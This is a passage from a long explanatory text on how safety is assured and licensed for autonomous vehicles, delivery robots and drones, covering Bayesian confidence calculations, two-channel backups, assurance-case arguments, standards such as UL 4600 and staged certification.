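This is because the two versions start with different evidence. Proofs and tests of the old version gave 90% confidence that it met the goal. For the new version, the assessor knows only how it compares with the old one, which guarantees just 70% confidence. If engineers repeated the proofs and tests on the new version and again justified 90%, it would need 69 million miles, and the assessor could ignore the old version's record. This is a good reason to reassess an update directly instead of arguing that the change was harmless. Developers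 can misjudge this, as Waymo's school bus failure showed.

A longer clean record for the old version can reduce confidence in the new one. With φ at 80%, the 74% in the table would fall to 54% if the old version had driven 10 billion clean miles. A car that only just met the goal would average about one death over that distance. The clean record is therefore evidence that the old version was much better than its goal, which makes the third situation more likely, where the update has made a nearly perfect car worse.

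*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, August 2026) develops this for a car that moves from winter to summer driving in the same city. This time the assessor has prior confidence in both settings, with θ at 80% in each for a goal of one failure in 10,000 scenarios. The limit is one in 1,000. Adverse scenarios make up 14% of winter driving and 9% of summer driving, and the paper uses this difference to motivate 90% confidence that summer is no worse than winter.

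In this example, 1,000 clean winter scenarios replace about 120 summer ones. The paper's stated inputs seem to give a figure nearer 160, but either way the assessor loses most of the winter record's value. The benefit also levels off, because however well the car drives in winter, there is still a 10% chance that it drives worse in summer, and only summer driving can reduce that chance.

The 90% is also a judgement. Rain and darkness are less common in summer, but there may be more cyclists and children on the streets. A count of adverse scenarios supports the comparison only if whoever listed them knew which situations this particular car handles badly.

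### When the log omits the type of failure

A conservative calculation can still be too optimistic if the operational log lacks detail. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) considers a run-time monitor that either allows a car's planned movement or intervenes. The monitor can fail by giving a false alarm or missing a danger. Unlike a detailed log, a coarse one records that the monitor failed but not which of these happened.

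The two logs support the same confidence until the monitor fails, but after one failure they can support very different levels. In one of the paper's cases, the monitor makes about 900 billion correct decisions and then one mistake. To recover the lost confidence, an assessor with the coarse log needs roughly 10 billion more correct decisions. An assessor who knows the type of failure needs about 10 trillion, or 1,000 times as many.

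Suppose the failure was a false alarm. If the monitor is good, it almost never gives false alarms, and its rare failures are nearly all missed dangers. An assessor with the detailed log therefore has strong evidence that the monitor is bad. With the coarse log, the assessor can compare the failure only with a good monitor's total failure rate, so it looks much less surprising.

The result also depends on what the assessor can say about each type of failure. The figure of 10 trillion assumes that neither type can be rarer than one in 10¹⁵ decisions. If the evidence sets a lower limit only on the total failure rate, a good monitor might never give false alarms. A single false alarm would then destroy the assessor's confidence, and no later record could restore it.

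The guarantee of conservatism therefore covers only the evidence and the statistical model used in the calculation. If existing records don't separate the two types of failure, Salako and Muhammad propose calculating the confidence for every possible split of the failures and using the lowest. Two failures, for example, could be two false alarms, two missed dangers, or one of each. An authority can avoid the problem by requiring detailed logs from the start.

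The usual assumption that each decision is an independent trial can also make the result too optimistic. Salako and Muhammad repeat one calculation for an assessor who doubts this assumption. As the record without failures grows, the assessor's confidence first rises but eventually falls towards zero. A very long run without failures could mean that the monitor is good, or that it has operated only in easy conditions that tend to persist.

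### A simple backup that may be perfect

The prior confidence used in these calculations often comes from the car's design, in particular from backing up a complex main system with a simple one that has been proved correct. Littlewood and Rushby worked out how much confidence such a backup justifies.

Multiplying the failure rates of two ordinary systems is usually wrong. If each fails on 1 demand in 1,000, they will probably fail together more often than once in a million, because a demand that is difficult for one is likely to be difficult for the other. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand*, make the same point about any two fallible channels. (A channel here is one of two systems that can each make the machine safe.)

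Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, avoid this problem by having an assessor estimate the probability that the backup contains any fault that could ever make it fail, instead of how often it fails. Their example is the Sizewell B nuclear power station in Britain, where either of two protection systems can shut down the reactor. The main system has about 100,000 lines of code, so nobody could plausibly claim that it was free of faults, and it was required to fail on no more than 1 demand in 1,000. The backup is hard-wired and much simpler.

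Call the main channel's failure probability pA and the probability that the backup is imperfect pB. Both channels can fail on the same demand only if the main channel fails and the backup is imperfect. To be cautious, Littlewood and Rushby assume that an imperfect backup fails every time the main channel does. Difficult demands no longer matter, because whether the backup contains a fault doesn't vary from one demand to the next. If pA is known, learning that the backup is imperfect does not change the chance that the main channel fails on a random demand. So

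probability that both fail ≤ pA × pB

If pA is 1 in 1,000 and pB is 1 in 100, both channels fail on at most 1 demand in 100,000.

In practice an assessor is uncertain about both numbers, and the doubts may be connected. If the main channel fails in a test because the engineers misunderstood a requirement, they may have misunderstood it for the backup too. Littlewood and Rushby therefore add a term C for causes common to both channels. With C at 1 in 100,000, the bound becomes

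C + (1 − C) × pA × pB ≈ 0.00001 + 0.00001 = 0.00002

or 1 in 50,000. By the zero-failure rule, a tester would need about 150,000 clean trials to show this directly with 95% confidence, about 50 times as many as for the main channel alone.

The formula applies under these conditions:

- Either channel can make the machine safe without help from the other.
- The trials of the main channel follow the operational profile, and the test oracle is reliable.
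- "Perfect" means that the backup will never have a critical failure. A valid proof from a faulty specification doesn't make it perfect.
- C covers everything the channels share, including sensors and misunderstood requirements.

The last condition limits the total. If better engineering reduced pA and pB to 1 in 10,000 each, their product would be 1 in 100 million, but the total would still be about 1 in 100,000 because of C. An alternative by Littlewood and Andrey Povyakalo doesn't use C. Someone who is 95% confident that pA is below 1 in 10,000, and 90% confident of the same for pB, can be 85% confident that both channels fail together less than once in 100 million demands. The remaining 15% doubt is the sum of the 5% doubt about pA and the 10% doubt about pB.

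Littlewood and Rushby admit that nobody has experience of assessing the probability of imperfection, and they call their figure of 1 in 100 very conservative. That may be true for a small hard-wired circuit, but it is less obvious for verified software, given the bugs that Fonseca and colleagues found around proved programs. Those programs were, however, much more complicated than a circuit that shuts down a reactor.

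Backups can also act when they shouldn't, and the main channel can't correct this. In 1997 the pilots of American Airlines Flight 903 were trying to recover from a series of stalls when their main instrument displays went blank. A monitor designed to treat roll rates above 40 degrees per second as faulty data had triggered a reset, but the aircraft was actually rolling that fast. The monitor met its specification, so a proof of its code would not have prevented the reset. For a driverless car, an assessor would need a separate limit on unnecessary emergency stops.

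### When a second argument adds little

Two lines of evidence may not cover for each other's weaknesses in the way that redundant channels in a system are meant to. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), which examines an argument that an AI model can't be misused for cyberattacks, suggests that several diverse sub-arguments might support more confidence than a chain in which every claim has to hold. Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, tested this idea mathematically for a proof combined with a set of trials.

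In this model, the claim is that the system fails on no more than 1 demand in 1,000. The proof depends on a specification and the trials depend on a test oracle, and either could be wrong. A faulty specification lets any system pass the proof, and a faulty oracle lets any system pass the trials. The errors may also be correlated, because people often derive the oracle from the specification.

In one example, a successful proof alone leaves 12% doubt about the claim, and so do 4,602 trials without a failure. Together they leave 4.5%, whereas multiplying the two doubts as if they were independent would give 1.4%.

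Other starting beliefs give worse results:

| Evidence | Confidence in example A | Confidence in example B |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 80.0% | 59.1% |
| Successful proof | 96.6% | 67.0% |
| Clean trials | 99.96% | 70.8% |
| Both | 96.7% | 67.0% |

In example A, adding a successful proof to clean trials lowers confidence from 99.96% to 96.7%. The assessor starts out almost certain that the specification is right, but thinks that a system built to it has only about a 1% chance of being perfect. The proof should nearly always fail if the specification is right, but is bound to succeed if the specification is wrong. A successful proof therefore raises the assessor's probability that the specification is wrong from 0.03% to nearly 4%. It also makes the trials weaker evidence, because the oracle probably shares any mistake in the specification.

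An engineer would be suspicious if a proof of a complicated program succeeded at the first attempt, because the specification might be too weak. For example, a deliberately damaged program still satisfied an IronFleet specification. Littlewood and Wright's example A shows that a second argument *can* lower confidence, but not how often this happens, since they found it by searching for extreme cases and acknowledge that some of its numbers look unrealistic.

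In Example B, almost 20,000 clean trials add less than a hundredth of a percentage point to the confidence from the proof. The assessor initially assigns a 43% probability to the specification and the oracle both being wrong. After the proof succeeds, nearly all the remaining doubt lies in that possibility, and trials judged by a faulty oracle can't reduce it. The money for more trials would be better spent on having people who have never seen the specification write a new oracle from the original safety requirements.

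### Where does the prior confidence come from?

The main objection to all these methods is that nobody agrees on how to obtain θ. The formula is exact, but two engineers could look at the same proofs and tests and choose 80% and 90%, and neither would be demonstrably wrong. In the earlier table, raising θ from 80% to 94% cuts the required distance from 144 million miles to 18 million. At 95% the car needs no road record at all, so a company that wants a licence has an incentive to favour a higher value.

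Zhao and colleagues suggest starting with the fraction of similar systems, proved and tested in a similar way, that turned out to be free of dangerous faults after long use. The assessor would then lower this fraction to allow for doubts about the data, and could raise it again after simulated driving without failures. *Conservative claims for the probability of perfection of a software-based system* also uses the operating experience of earlier, similar systems.

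This could work for simple monitors and protection systems, which engineers have built in large numbers. It is much less promising for the death rate of a driverless car. The zero-failure rule requires 29 earlier systems, all of them good, to show with 95% confidence that more than 90% of such systems are good. Showing that just one of them met the goal of 1.09 deaths per 10 billion miles would take about 27 billion miles of driving without a death.

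The other answer is to accept that θ is a judgement and make it as disciplined as possible. Bishop and colleagues expected expert judgement to remain part of such cases because so much of the uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge. Salako and Muhammad point to formal methods of questioning experts, which NUREG-1150, an American study of nuclear risks, used where experimental data were lacking. These methods are meant to make judgements transparent and repeatable and to reduce bias, not to discover a single correct value. If several values remain defensible, Salako and Muhammad recommend recalculating the result for each.

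An authority could turn that advice into a rule by requiring the distance that would satisfy the most sceptical credible expert. If the experts' figures ranged from 80% to 94%, the company would have to drive 144 million miles. The authority should insist that the experts settle on θ before they see the road record. Otherwise, the same clean miles could count twice, first in the prior confidence and again in the update.

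Defenders of the method can fairly say that the alternatives have the same problem. The uniform prior contains an absurd belief about the car, and it happens to require almost the same distance as the classical rule. The classical rule needs no prior, but an authority that uses it still has to decide how likely the car was to be bad in the first place. Conservative Bayesian inference at least expresses this judgement as a number that others can see and challenge.

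Stating prior beliefs openly doesn't supply evidence for them. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that researchers still need to investigate how to support prior beliefs strong enough for the safety levels people want from driverless cars. Until someone finds a way, an authority that accepts 69 million miles instead of 275 million is using an expert's opinion in place of about 200 million miles of driving.

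## Writing one assurance argument from three kinds of evidence

An authority that relies on an expert's opinion needs to see the reasons for it, which a figure such as 90% doesn't give. Engineers set out those reasons in the system's assurance case, the written argument that connects a claim to its evidence.

### Claims, evidence and objections

The author begins with a top claim precise enough for a fact to contradict it. "The robot is safe" is too vague, because people could disagree about whether a minor injury such as a bruised shin counts. The author then adds context, such as the operating domain and the meaning of each term, and keeps dividing the top claim into sub-claims until a proof or a test report can support each one directly.

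Many engineers draw the assurance argument as a diagram in goal structuring notation (GSN), which Tim Kelly developed in 1998. A rectangle contains a claim, which GSN calls a goal. A parallelogram contains a strategy, meaning the way the author has divided the claim, and a circle contains evidence. An arrow with a solid head runs from a claim to whatever supports it, and one with a hollow head runs to its context. A small hollow diamond under a claim means the author has not finished supporting it.

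Yan, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Evidence Generation for Assurance Cases of Control Software for Robots*, reproduce a standard example, a diagram whose top claim is that a control system is acceptably safe to operate. One of its two sub-claims is that engineers have eliminated or sufficiently reduced every identified hazard. The strategy is to deal with the hazards one at a time, on the assumption that the engineers have identified them all. If they overlooked one, every other box in the diagram could be correct and the system could still be dangerous.

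A good case therefore also includes defeaters, which are reasons the argument might fail. *LLMs as Judges* (Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025) describes two kinds that GSN can represent. A rebutting defeater is a counter-argument to the claim, for example that a robot ran over someone's foot in a trial. An undercutting defeater weakens the support for a claim without contradicting it. For example, if testers measured the brakes only with new tyres, their figures may be accurate but not support a claim about robots with worn tyres.

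The author has to answer each defeater with new evidence, a change to the system or a narrower claim, or state it as a remaining doubt. Gohar and Hunter (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases*, found that engineers had no structured way to look for defeaters, and sorted real examples into seven broad categories that others can reuse. *Defeater Cards* (2026) recommends recording why somebody raised each defeater, how serious it is, and the reason for any later dismissal. Suppose an engineer dismisses the objection about tyres because the maintenance team replaces them every three months. If the company later extends the interval to six months, a reviewer can find the recorded reason and reopen the question.

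### A case for the delivery robot

The delivery robot's braking theorem can be the centre of a complete case. The top claim is that, in one named district, a moving robot touches a person at most once per 100,000 kilometres. Like the proof, this claim excludes contact with a robot that has already stopped. The rate and the other figures in this example are invented.

An early draft would probably list the four assumptions already identified for the proof, about the brakes, the control interval, the measured distance and the movement of the obstacle. A reviewer who asked how a robot could obey the rule and still hit someone would find a fifth assumption, that the robot has room to stop at the start. This can fail if a child runs out from behind a parked van five metres ahead. For the theorem to apply in such cases, the engineers have to make the robot treat the edge of anything it can't see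 past as a possible person.

If people can approach at up to 4 m/s, a running pace, a robot travelling at 10 m/s needs about 20 metres of clear space before it may accelerate. Five metres from a parked van, it must have slowed to about 3.4 m/s.

| Claim | Evidence | Assumption | Who checks the assumption? | What happens if it fails? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The robot stops before it touches anyone | Proof of the braking rule | The next five claims are true, and the code matches the model | Test engineers, and a reviewer who did not build the model | The theorem no longer applies; the robot brakes if its monitor notices |
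| The brakes deliver at least 5 m/s² | Track tests on the district's surfaces, wet and dry | Tyres and surfaces in service are no worse | Maintenance staff, and a monitor that measures every stop | Engineers put a lower figure in the rule or keep robots in when it rains |
| The controller runs at least every 0.1 seconds | Track tests with the processor fully loaded | The load in service is never heavier | Engineers, using a separate on-board clock | The robot brakes, and engineers withdraw the software release |
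| The robot detects people in time and never overestimates their distance | Scenario tests, simulated and on a track | The tests resemble the district's people, clothing and light | Independent reviewers, using street recordings | Engineers add scenarios; the authority excludes the bad conditions |
| Nobody rushes at the robot faster than 4 m/s | Video survey of the streets | The survey includes school runs and festivals | Field staff, who repeat it each season | Engineers assume a higher speed, and the robot leaves more room |
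| Nobody appears too close for the robot to stop | Scenario tests near vans and doorways | The robot recognises every hiding place | Field staff, who review sudden stops | The robot slows further in narrow streets |
| The assumptions fail rarely enough for the top claim | Field monitoring | The logs contain nearly every failure | An auditor, who stages failures and looks for them in the logs | The authority treats the failure rate as unknown |

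The theorem converts a rare event into several events that are easier to observe. If the proof is valid and the code matches the model, a moving robot can touch someone only when at least one of the five assumptions is false. So

rate of moving contacts ≤ sum of the rates at which the assumptions fail when a person is in the way

Because the rates are added rather than multiplied, this limit holds even if the failures tend to occur together, as they might when rain weakens the brakes and blurs the camera.

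Suppose the robot has to brake for a person about once per kilometre. The top claim then allows ten moving contacts in a million encounters. The team might allot six of the ten to detection failures and one each to weak brakes, late control, people who rush at the robot, and people who appear too late.

The braking claim is fairly easy to support because each test measures deceleration rather than just recording a pass or fail. If deceleration on the worst surface averages 6.5 m/s² with a standard deviation of 0.3, the required 5 m/s² is five standard deviations below the average. If the results are normally distributed, the probability of one that low is about 1 in 3.5 million. Stops on spilled oil don't fit that distribution, so the monitor still has to measure every stop in service.

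Detection is much harder to demonstrate. By the zero-failure rule, 3,000 trials without a failure rule out only failure rates above about 1 in 1,000, which is more than 160 times the allotted rate. To support the allotted rate, the team would need about 500,000 encounters without a failure. A hundred robots each travelling 50 kilometres a day would have that many encounters in 100 days, but only by working among the public. Until then, an honest author would put the hollow diamond under the detection claim. This is one reason for an authority to grant a licence in stages.

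Counting detection failures in service is also difficult, because when a robot fails to see someone, the person usually steps aside and the log looks normal. Reviewers can find some of these cases by examining recordings from a second sensor, but they will miss anyone whom both sensors missed. The auditor therefore stages encounters in which staff in dark coats walk in front of robots at recorded times, and checks how many of these encounters appear in the logs.

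In general, each assumption behind one kind of evidence becomes a claim for another kind to support. The proof assumes a braking strength, so track tests have to establish it. Those tests assume that tyres in service are no worse than those tested, so the field record has to confirm it. The field record assumes that the logs are complete, which a controlled experiment can test. The chain eventually reaches assumptions that nobody can test in advance, such as that next winter will resemble the last. Someone with the authority to accept the risk then has to decide whether the assumption is reasonable, and the case should name that person.

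### What UL 4600 requires

UL 4600, *Evaluation of Autonomous Products*, is a safety standard for vehicles that operate without human supervision. The standards organisation UL issued the third edition in 2023. It requires a developer to build a safety case and gives long lists of topics that the case should address. According to UL's *Intent and key principles*, the standard doesn't set performance criteria or define what counts as a pass. UL calls the requirements "necessary, but possibly not sufficient". A developer can therefore follow the standard and still produce a car that crashes more often than a particular authority accepts.

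UL 4600 also requires safety performance indicators, which check the written case against what happens on the road. *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* (Koopman and Kane, 2021) describes an indicator as a measured quantity with a threshold, attached to a particular claim. If the measurement is on the wrong side of the threshold, the claim is false and the developer has to correct the case. How smoothly a car corners is a safety performance indicator only if a safety claim depends on it.

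The threshold often applies to the whole fleet, not to one vehicle. Suppose the delivery robots have driven 50,000 kilometres in total. At the highest rate that the top claim allows, there would be a 39% chance of at least one moving contact, so a single contact would not refute the claimed rate. The chance of three or more contacts would be 1.4%, so a developer could sensibly set the threshold at three.

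*Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes lagging indicators, such as collisions, from leading ones, such as unexpected emergency stops, which can give warning before anyone is hurt. UL 4600 does not allow a developer to rely on lagging indicators alone. When an indicator crosses its threshold, the developer may have to correct the safety case, change the software, reduce the vehicles' speed, keep them out of certain areas or, in an extreme case, ground the fleet.

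Ratiu and colleagues also list ways the indicators can fail. A claim can be false while its indicator looks normal, a large case contains too many claims to monitor them all, and a warning may come too late to act on. They propose additional indicators to detect these problems. One is a loss that occurs when no lower-level indicator has crossed its threshold.

An indicator of this kind would be especially informative for the delivery robot. If a moving robot touched someone while the logs showed that every assumption held, either the logs would be wrong or the proof would not describe the real robot. One such contact would refute that part of the case, even if the overall rate were far below the limit.

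### Guidance for learned components and road vehicles

The University of York has published two guides. SACE (2022) covers the whole autonomous system in its environment, including what the system should do when it is outside its operating domain. AMLAS covers a single learned component. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the six stages of AMLAS: defining the component's role in the system, writing its safety requirements, collecting data, training the model, verifying it and deploying it. Each stage has a template for the part of the argument it supports.

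The worked example is a network that recognises British road signs. Its training images came from Germany, so the developers would have to remove signs that don't exist in Britain. Too few of the images showed heavy rain, so the developers added synthetic ones. An assessor would then want evidence that synthetic rain resembles real rain closely enough, an assumption that is easy to miss when the report covers it in a short entry.

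At the verification stage, AMLAS applies much the same rule as the robot case. A developer who offers test results must also argue that the test data are sufficient and that the test platform resembles the real one, while one who offers a proof must argue that the formal model represents both the network and its surroundings. In the example, a verification tool finds how much simulated fog the sign recogniser can tolerate. This result helps only if the fog it meets in service is thinner than that, so somebody has to measure real fog and relate it to simulated fog.

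In April 2025, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published ISO/TS 5083, *Road vehicles* (2025). It covers the whole life of an automated driving system, from criteria for acceptable risk through design and testing to field monitoring and software changes. It describes a layered safety case, and one of its validation examples uses calculated collision rates. It exempts systems that were already in operation or development when it was published. By December 2025, ISO had listed it for revision.

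Assurance 2.0 is a method of argument, not a product standard. In *Assurance 2.0* (2020), Bloomfield and Rushby write that conventional assurance cases have worked well for traditional safety-critical systems but work poorly for autonomous systems based on machine learning. Their method requires more explicit reasoning at each step. One of its tools is the side claim, which explains why the evidence or sub-claims are enough. In the robot case, a side claim would state that the proof has exactly five assumptions about the robot and its surroundings. The incident with the child behind the van would have shown that a version listing only four was false.

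According to *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024), an assessor using Assurance 2.0 should consider a case from three perspectives. The positive perspective covers the argument for the claim, the negative covers the search for defeaters, and the residual covers the remaining doubts that somebody must accept. The residual perspective is useful to an authority because it separates doubts the developer has answered from those the developer has merely accepted.

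### Regenerating proofs when the robot changes

An assurance case can go out of date as soon as an engineer changes the software. Developers often run proofs separately and cite the results in the case, so an old result can remain there after the model has changed. Yan and colleagues built software to prevent this. Engineers describe the robot's control program in RoboChart, a diagram language with an exact mathematical meaning, and enter each requirement by filling in a template. Their software turns the requirement into a formula, sends it to a suitable verification tool, and attaches the result to the right claim. After a change to the model, the engineers run the process again and the new result, pass or fail, replaces the old one.

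They tried it on four machines:

| Machine | Properties checked | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Mail-delivery robot | Risk of running out of power, average moves before that happens, and possibility of avoiding getting stuck | Probabilistic model checking |
| Paint-spraying robot | Correct response of the high-voltage controller, including when its power supply is off | Model checking |
| Underwater vehicle | No deadlock in the program that prevents collisions | Theorem proving |
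| Robot that unscrews laptop screens | Replies to image requests, and no deadlock in the planner | Model checking |

Verifying the underwater vehicle required a theorem prover because its model includes real-valued quantities, which the model checker could not handle. On every machine, the new software took less than 0.7 seconds to write the formulas and update the case. Verification took longer; one requirement for the mail robot took about 40 seconds to verify at each of eight offices.

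People still spend 5 to 10 minutes entering each requirement, but they avoid 3 to 10 minutes of writing a formula and another minute or two of updating the case. An expert who checks a requirement only once saves little or no time. The method helps more when the robot changes, because engineers can repeat every check without entering the requirements again. They still have to investigate failures by hand, because the software doesn't transfer counterexamples into the case. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that their models were small, with at most 25 states in the diagram.

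Evidence can be up to date and still be weak. The mail robot's case uses three results to support the claim that it delivers the mail. The first is that the probability of running out of power is below 50% at each of eight offices. A robot with a 12.5% probability at every office would meet this requirement, although it would be certain to run out at one of them. The second is that the robot makes more than eight moves on average before its battery is empty. If it starts with 20 units of charge and uses one per move, as described, it can't run out in fewer than 20 moves. The third is that at least one possible run avoids getting stuck. The example demonstrates the software, as intended, but an authority would need much stronger requirements.

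*Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar tool for a robot that inspects a nuclear store. The robot slows down when radiation passes one threshold and stops when it passes a higher one. Each time an engineer saves the file of required properties, the tool runs a probabilistic model checker and rewrites the corresponding part of the assurance case. Engineers still have to link results from a second model checker by hand. The researchers also planned run-time monitors that would reopen a claim when one of its assumptions failed, but had not yet built them.

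One of the properties shows why somebody has to read the formulas as well as the results. According to its description, warning-level radiation *always* puts the robot into caution mode. The formula requires only that warning-level radiation and caution mode occur together at least once, so a robot that ignored the first warning and responded to the second would satisfy it. A separate check covers the speed command after each radiation reading, so the robot may still behave correctly. But regenerating the case automatically would copy the mistaken description into it each time.

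### Confirmation bias and the Nimrod

The best-known criticism of safety cases is that they encourage confirmation bias, because an engineer whose job is to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is. *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) lists this and three other published criticisms: poor guidance on writing arguments, dependence on a good regulatory culture, and difficulty expressing uncertainty.

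*CoDefeater* (2024) gives the Nimrod, a British military aircraft, as an example. In September 2006, one caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had probably reached a hot air duct. The year before, engineers had completed a safety case for the Nimrod that was meant to find such dangers.

*The Nimrod Review* (2009), the official review led by Charles Haddon-Cave, found that the people involved had widely assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. They treated the safety case as paperwork. The contractor left about 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified, and did not make this clear to its customer.

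The review is strong evidence that a safety case can fail badly, though a single accident can't establish how often this happens. It also illustrates a danger of combining different kinds of evidence. Thirty years of flying was real field evidence, but people used it as a reason not to examine the design closely, and a fire hazard that needs several conditions to coincide can easily stay hidden for that long.

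Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but make them shorter and have people who know the aircraft write them. He suggested calling them "risk cases" so that writers would look for danger instead of trying to demonstrate safety. Defenders of Assurance 2.0 have a similar answer. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) describes how reviewers search for defeaters and construct counter-cases, which are arguments that the claim is false. This is a good answer if the reviewers are independent and have enough time. If the person who writes the case also chooses the defeaters, the same bias may affect that choice.

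Lack of time seriously limits how well reviewers can check an assurance case. Yu and colleagues cite an air traffic control case that may exceed 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 other documents. Reviewers of long cases may end up checking the presentation instead of the argument, and they usually know less about the system than its developers do. Yu and colleagues tested four language models as reviewers, including GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-R1. The models found some real problems, but also invented others and gave advice too general to be useful. They are now well behind the best available models, so current ones may do better. Human reviewers would still have to check that an AI reviewer had not made the same mistake as an AI author.

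### Do safety cases prevent accidents?

There is little direct evidence that writing a safety case makes a system safer. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, raised this problem in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011). Decades of use in industry can't substitute for a controlled comparison, because an industry that introduces safety cases after a disaster often gets a stricter regulator and better equipment at the same time. A later fall in accidents could have any of these causes.

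Supporters can fairly reply that serious accidents are too rare for a trial to measure, and that other ways of approving systems have the same problem, but neither point shows that safety cases work. Researchers could test the narrower claim that a structured argument helps reviewers find flaws. They could give two groups of reviewers the same evidence with known flaws hidden in it, one group with a structured argument and the other with a conventional checklist, and count how many flaws each group found. This would test one of the main reasons for writing the argument down, though it would not measure accidents prevented.

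A simpler reason to write the argument down is that it helps keep different kinds of evidence consistent. Without a written argument, the team that proves the braking rule and the team that tests the brakes could use different figures without anyone noticing. The table for the delivery robot requires both teams to state the same number. A well-organised spreadsheet might provide most of this benefit without GSN.

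### Confidence scores

Some methods score the finished case. One of them, Baconian probability, counts the defeaters that the author has resolved and the total identified. A case with five resolved out of eight scores 5|8. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* points out that the method doesn't define how much confidence each resolved defeater should add.

The score is also easy to manipulate. If the author adds ten trivial objections and answers them all, 5|8 becomes 15|18. Anyone who reads these pairs as fractions will see an increase from 63% to 83%, although the three serious doubts are unchanged. *Defeater Cards* warns about such "confidence-inflating" defeaters and about numerical measures that create an illusion of rigour. In a 2017 review of methods for calculating confidence in assurance arguments, Graydon and Holloway of NASA found that the methods could give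 implausible results. Proponents had usually supported them with illustrative examples instead of experiments or historical studies.

The same difficulty arises in safety cases proposed for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. When *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* applied Assurance 2.0 to an argument about cyber misuse, it found that practitioners had to propose their own thresholds for sufficient evidence. One step of the method counted only the evidence that monitoring could detect misuse at all and left out a doubt about whether it would do so in time, so the resulting figure could be high even if every warning came too late.

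Bloomfield and Rushby themselves hold that no single measurement can express confidence in a case. Scores can still help a team decide where to work next, since a claim with a low score probably needs attention. The conservative calculations for failure rates are better justified, but they cover only the part of a case that their statistical model describes. For the rest of the case, a list of the three unresolved defeaters would be more useful to an authority than the score 15|18.

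## Granting, widening and withdrawing a licence in stages

A narrow first licence would let the delivery robot's developer record the encounters with the public that it still needs to support its detection claim. The developer would run a few robots in the easiest conditions in which they are still useful, then use their operating record as evidence for a wider licence. If the software changes or the record worsens, the authority examines the robot again and may narrow, suspend or withdraw the licence.

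### Where to start and what to add next

Tate and colleagues give the example of a drone that plans its own reconnaissance flights. Strong wind pushes the drone off its path and makes its speed estimates less accurate. These errors do little harm over flat ground, but they can cause a collision near trees, buildings and utility poles. The authority therefore licenses the drone first for light winds over flat terrain. It then extends the licence to stronger winds or to terrain with obstacles, but not to both at once, before finally granting a general licence.

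The order of the stages matters because the danger comes from combining trees with strong wind. A year of safe flying over windy fields and another among trees in still air would not show that the drone can fly among trees in strong wind. The last stage needs further evidence, such as trials in an empty wood on a windy day. To apply the wind limit, the operator should measure the wind with a reliable instrument on the ground, because a drone that misjudges its speed in strong wind may misjudge the wind too.

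Tate and colleagues would allow the first deployment as soon as the licensed conditions are useful enough to justify it. The authority can also license operation under close human control first and more independent modes later.

Automated driving has already expanded in similar stages. UN Regulation 157 covers systems that keep a car in its lane without the driver's attention, on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists. It originally limited them to 60 km/h, and an amendment raised the limit to 130 km/h from January 2023. Waymo has expanded its service city by city, and by early 2026 the public could use it in ten American cities (Liu, Boyd and colleagues, *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, 2026).

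### Dynamic certification

Bakirtzis, Carr and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamic Certification for Autonomous Systems*, treat the licence as a list of permitted uses, each paired with a context, which the authority keeps revising. They divide testing into three stages:

- Early-phase testing happens in the laboratory. Engineers check that the parts work together and build a model of the system and its surroundings.
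- Transitional testing uses realistic simulation or a controlled site, such as an industrial park with little traffic. Testers deliberately put the system in hard situations to find where it fails.
- Confirmatory testing takes place in real service, within the permitted uses and contexts. The authority monitors closely at first and relaxes as evidence accumulates.

An unexpected result at any stage can return the system to an earlier one. Another purpose of confirmatory testing is to find machines that do what their designers intended but not what their users want. This mismatch may become clear only when untrained people use the machines.

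Formal models are most useful early, when the design is still easy to change. In the paper's example, a delivery drone must land on the spot whenever it loses its wireless connection, so it might land on a delivery robot. The model reduces the streets to a grid on which the robot moves at random. At each step the drone loses its connection with probability p₁ and, once on the ground, regains it with probability p₂. The requirement is that no crash happens before the drone delivers its package.

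Nobody knows p₁ or p₂ at the start, so the engineers leave them as parameters. A probabilistic model checker then finds the drone's best strategy and its chance of success for a range of values. If p₁ and p₂ are equal, the drone succeeds at least 93% of the time. If later tests showed that they differ, the engineers would return to the model and calculate the result for each pair of values.

The authority could turn this calculation into a licence condition by permitting flights only where p₁ is at most 0.15, which a suburb could satisfy but a city of concrete buildings might not. The developer could fit a better radio, ask for more signal towers, or have the drone land only on roofs. With suitable roofs, the strategy succeeds whatever the values of p₁ and p₂, though the drone may wait so long for a clear path that it risks running out of battery. A real authority would be unlikely to accept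 a 7% failure rate, but the example shows how testers can use a proof to decide which quantity to measure.

Bakirtzis and colleagues compare their scheme to drug approval, in which a medicine is tested in increasingly large trials and monitored after approval. They acknowledge that the FDA's procedures would not transfer directly, but describe them as an "existence proof" that staged certification can work.

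Driverless cars differ from drugs in several ways that matter for licensing. A drug stays the same after its trials, while a car's software may change every few weeks. Drug trials can randomly assign consenting volunteers to a drug or a placebo, but a driverless car also puts pedestrians at risk without their consent. One software fault can also affect the whole fleet on the same day. However, cars are easier to restrict to their licensed use. A developer can program a car to stay on the licensed streets, whereas American doctors may prescribe an approved drug for conditions that the authority never assessed.

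### How large can the next step be?

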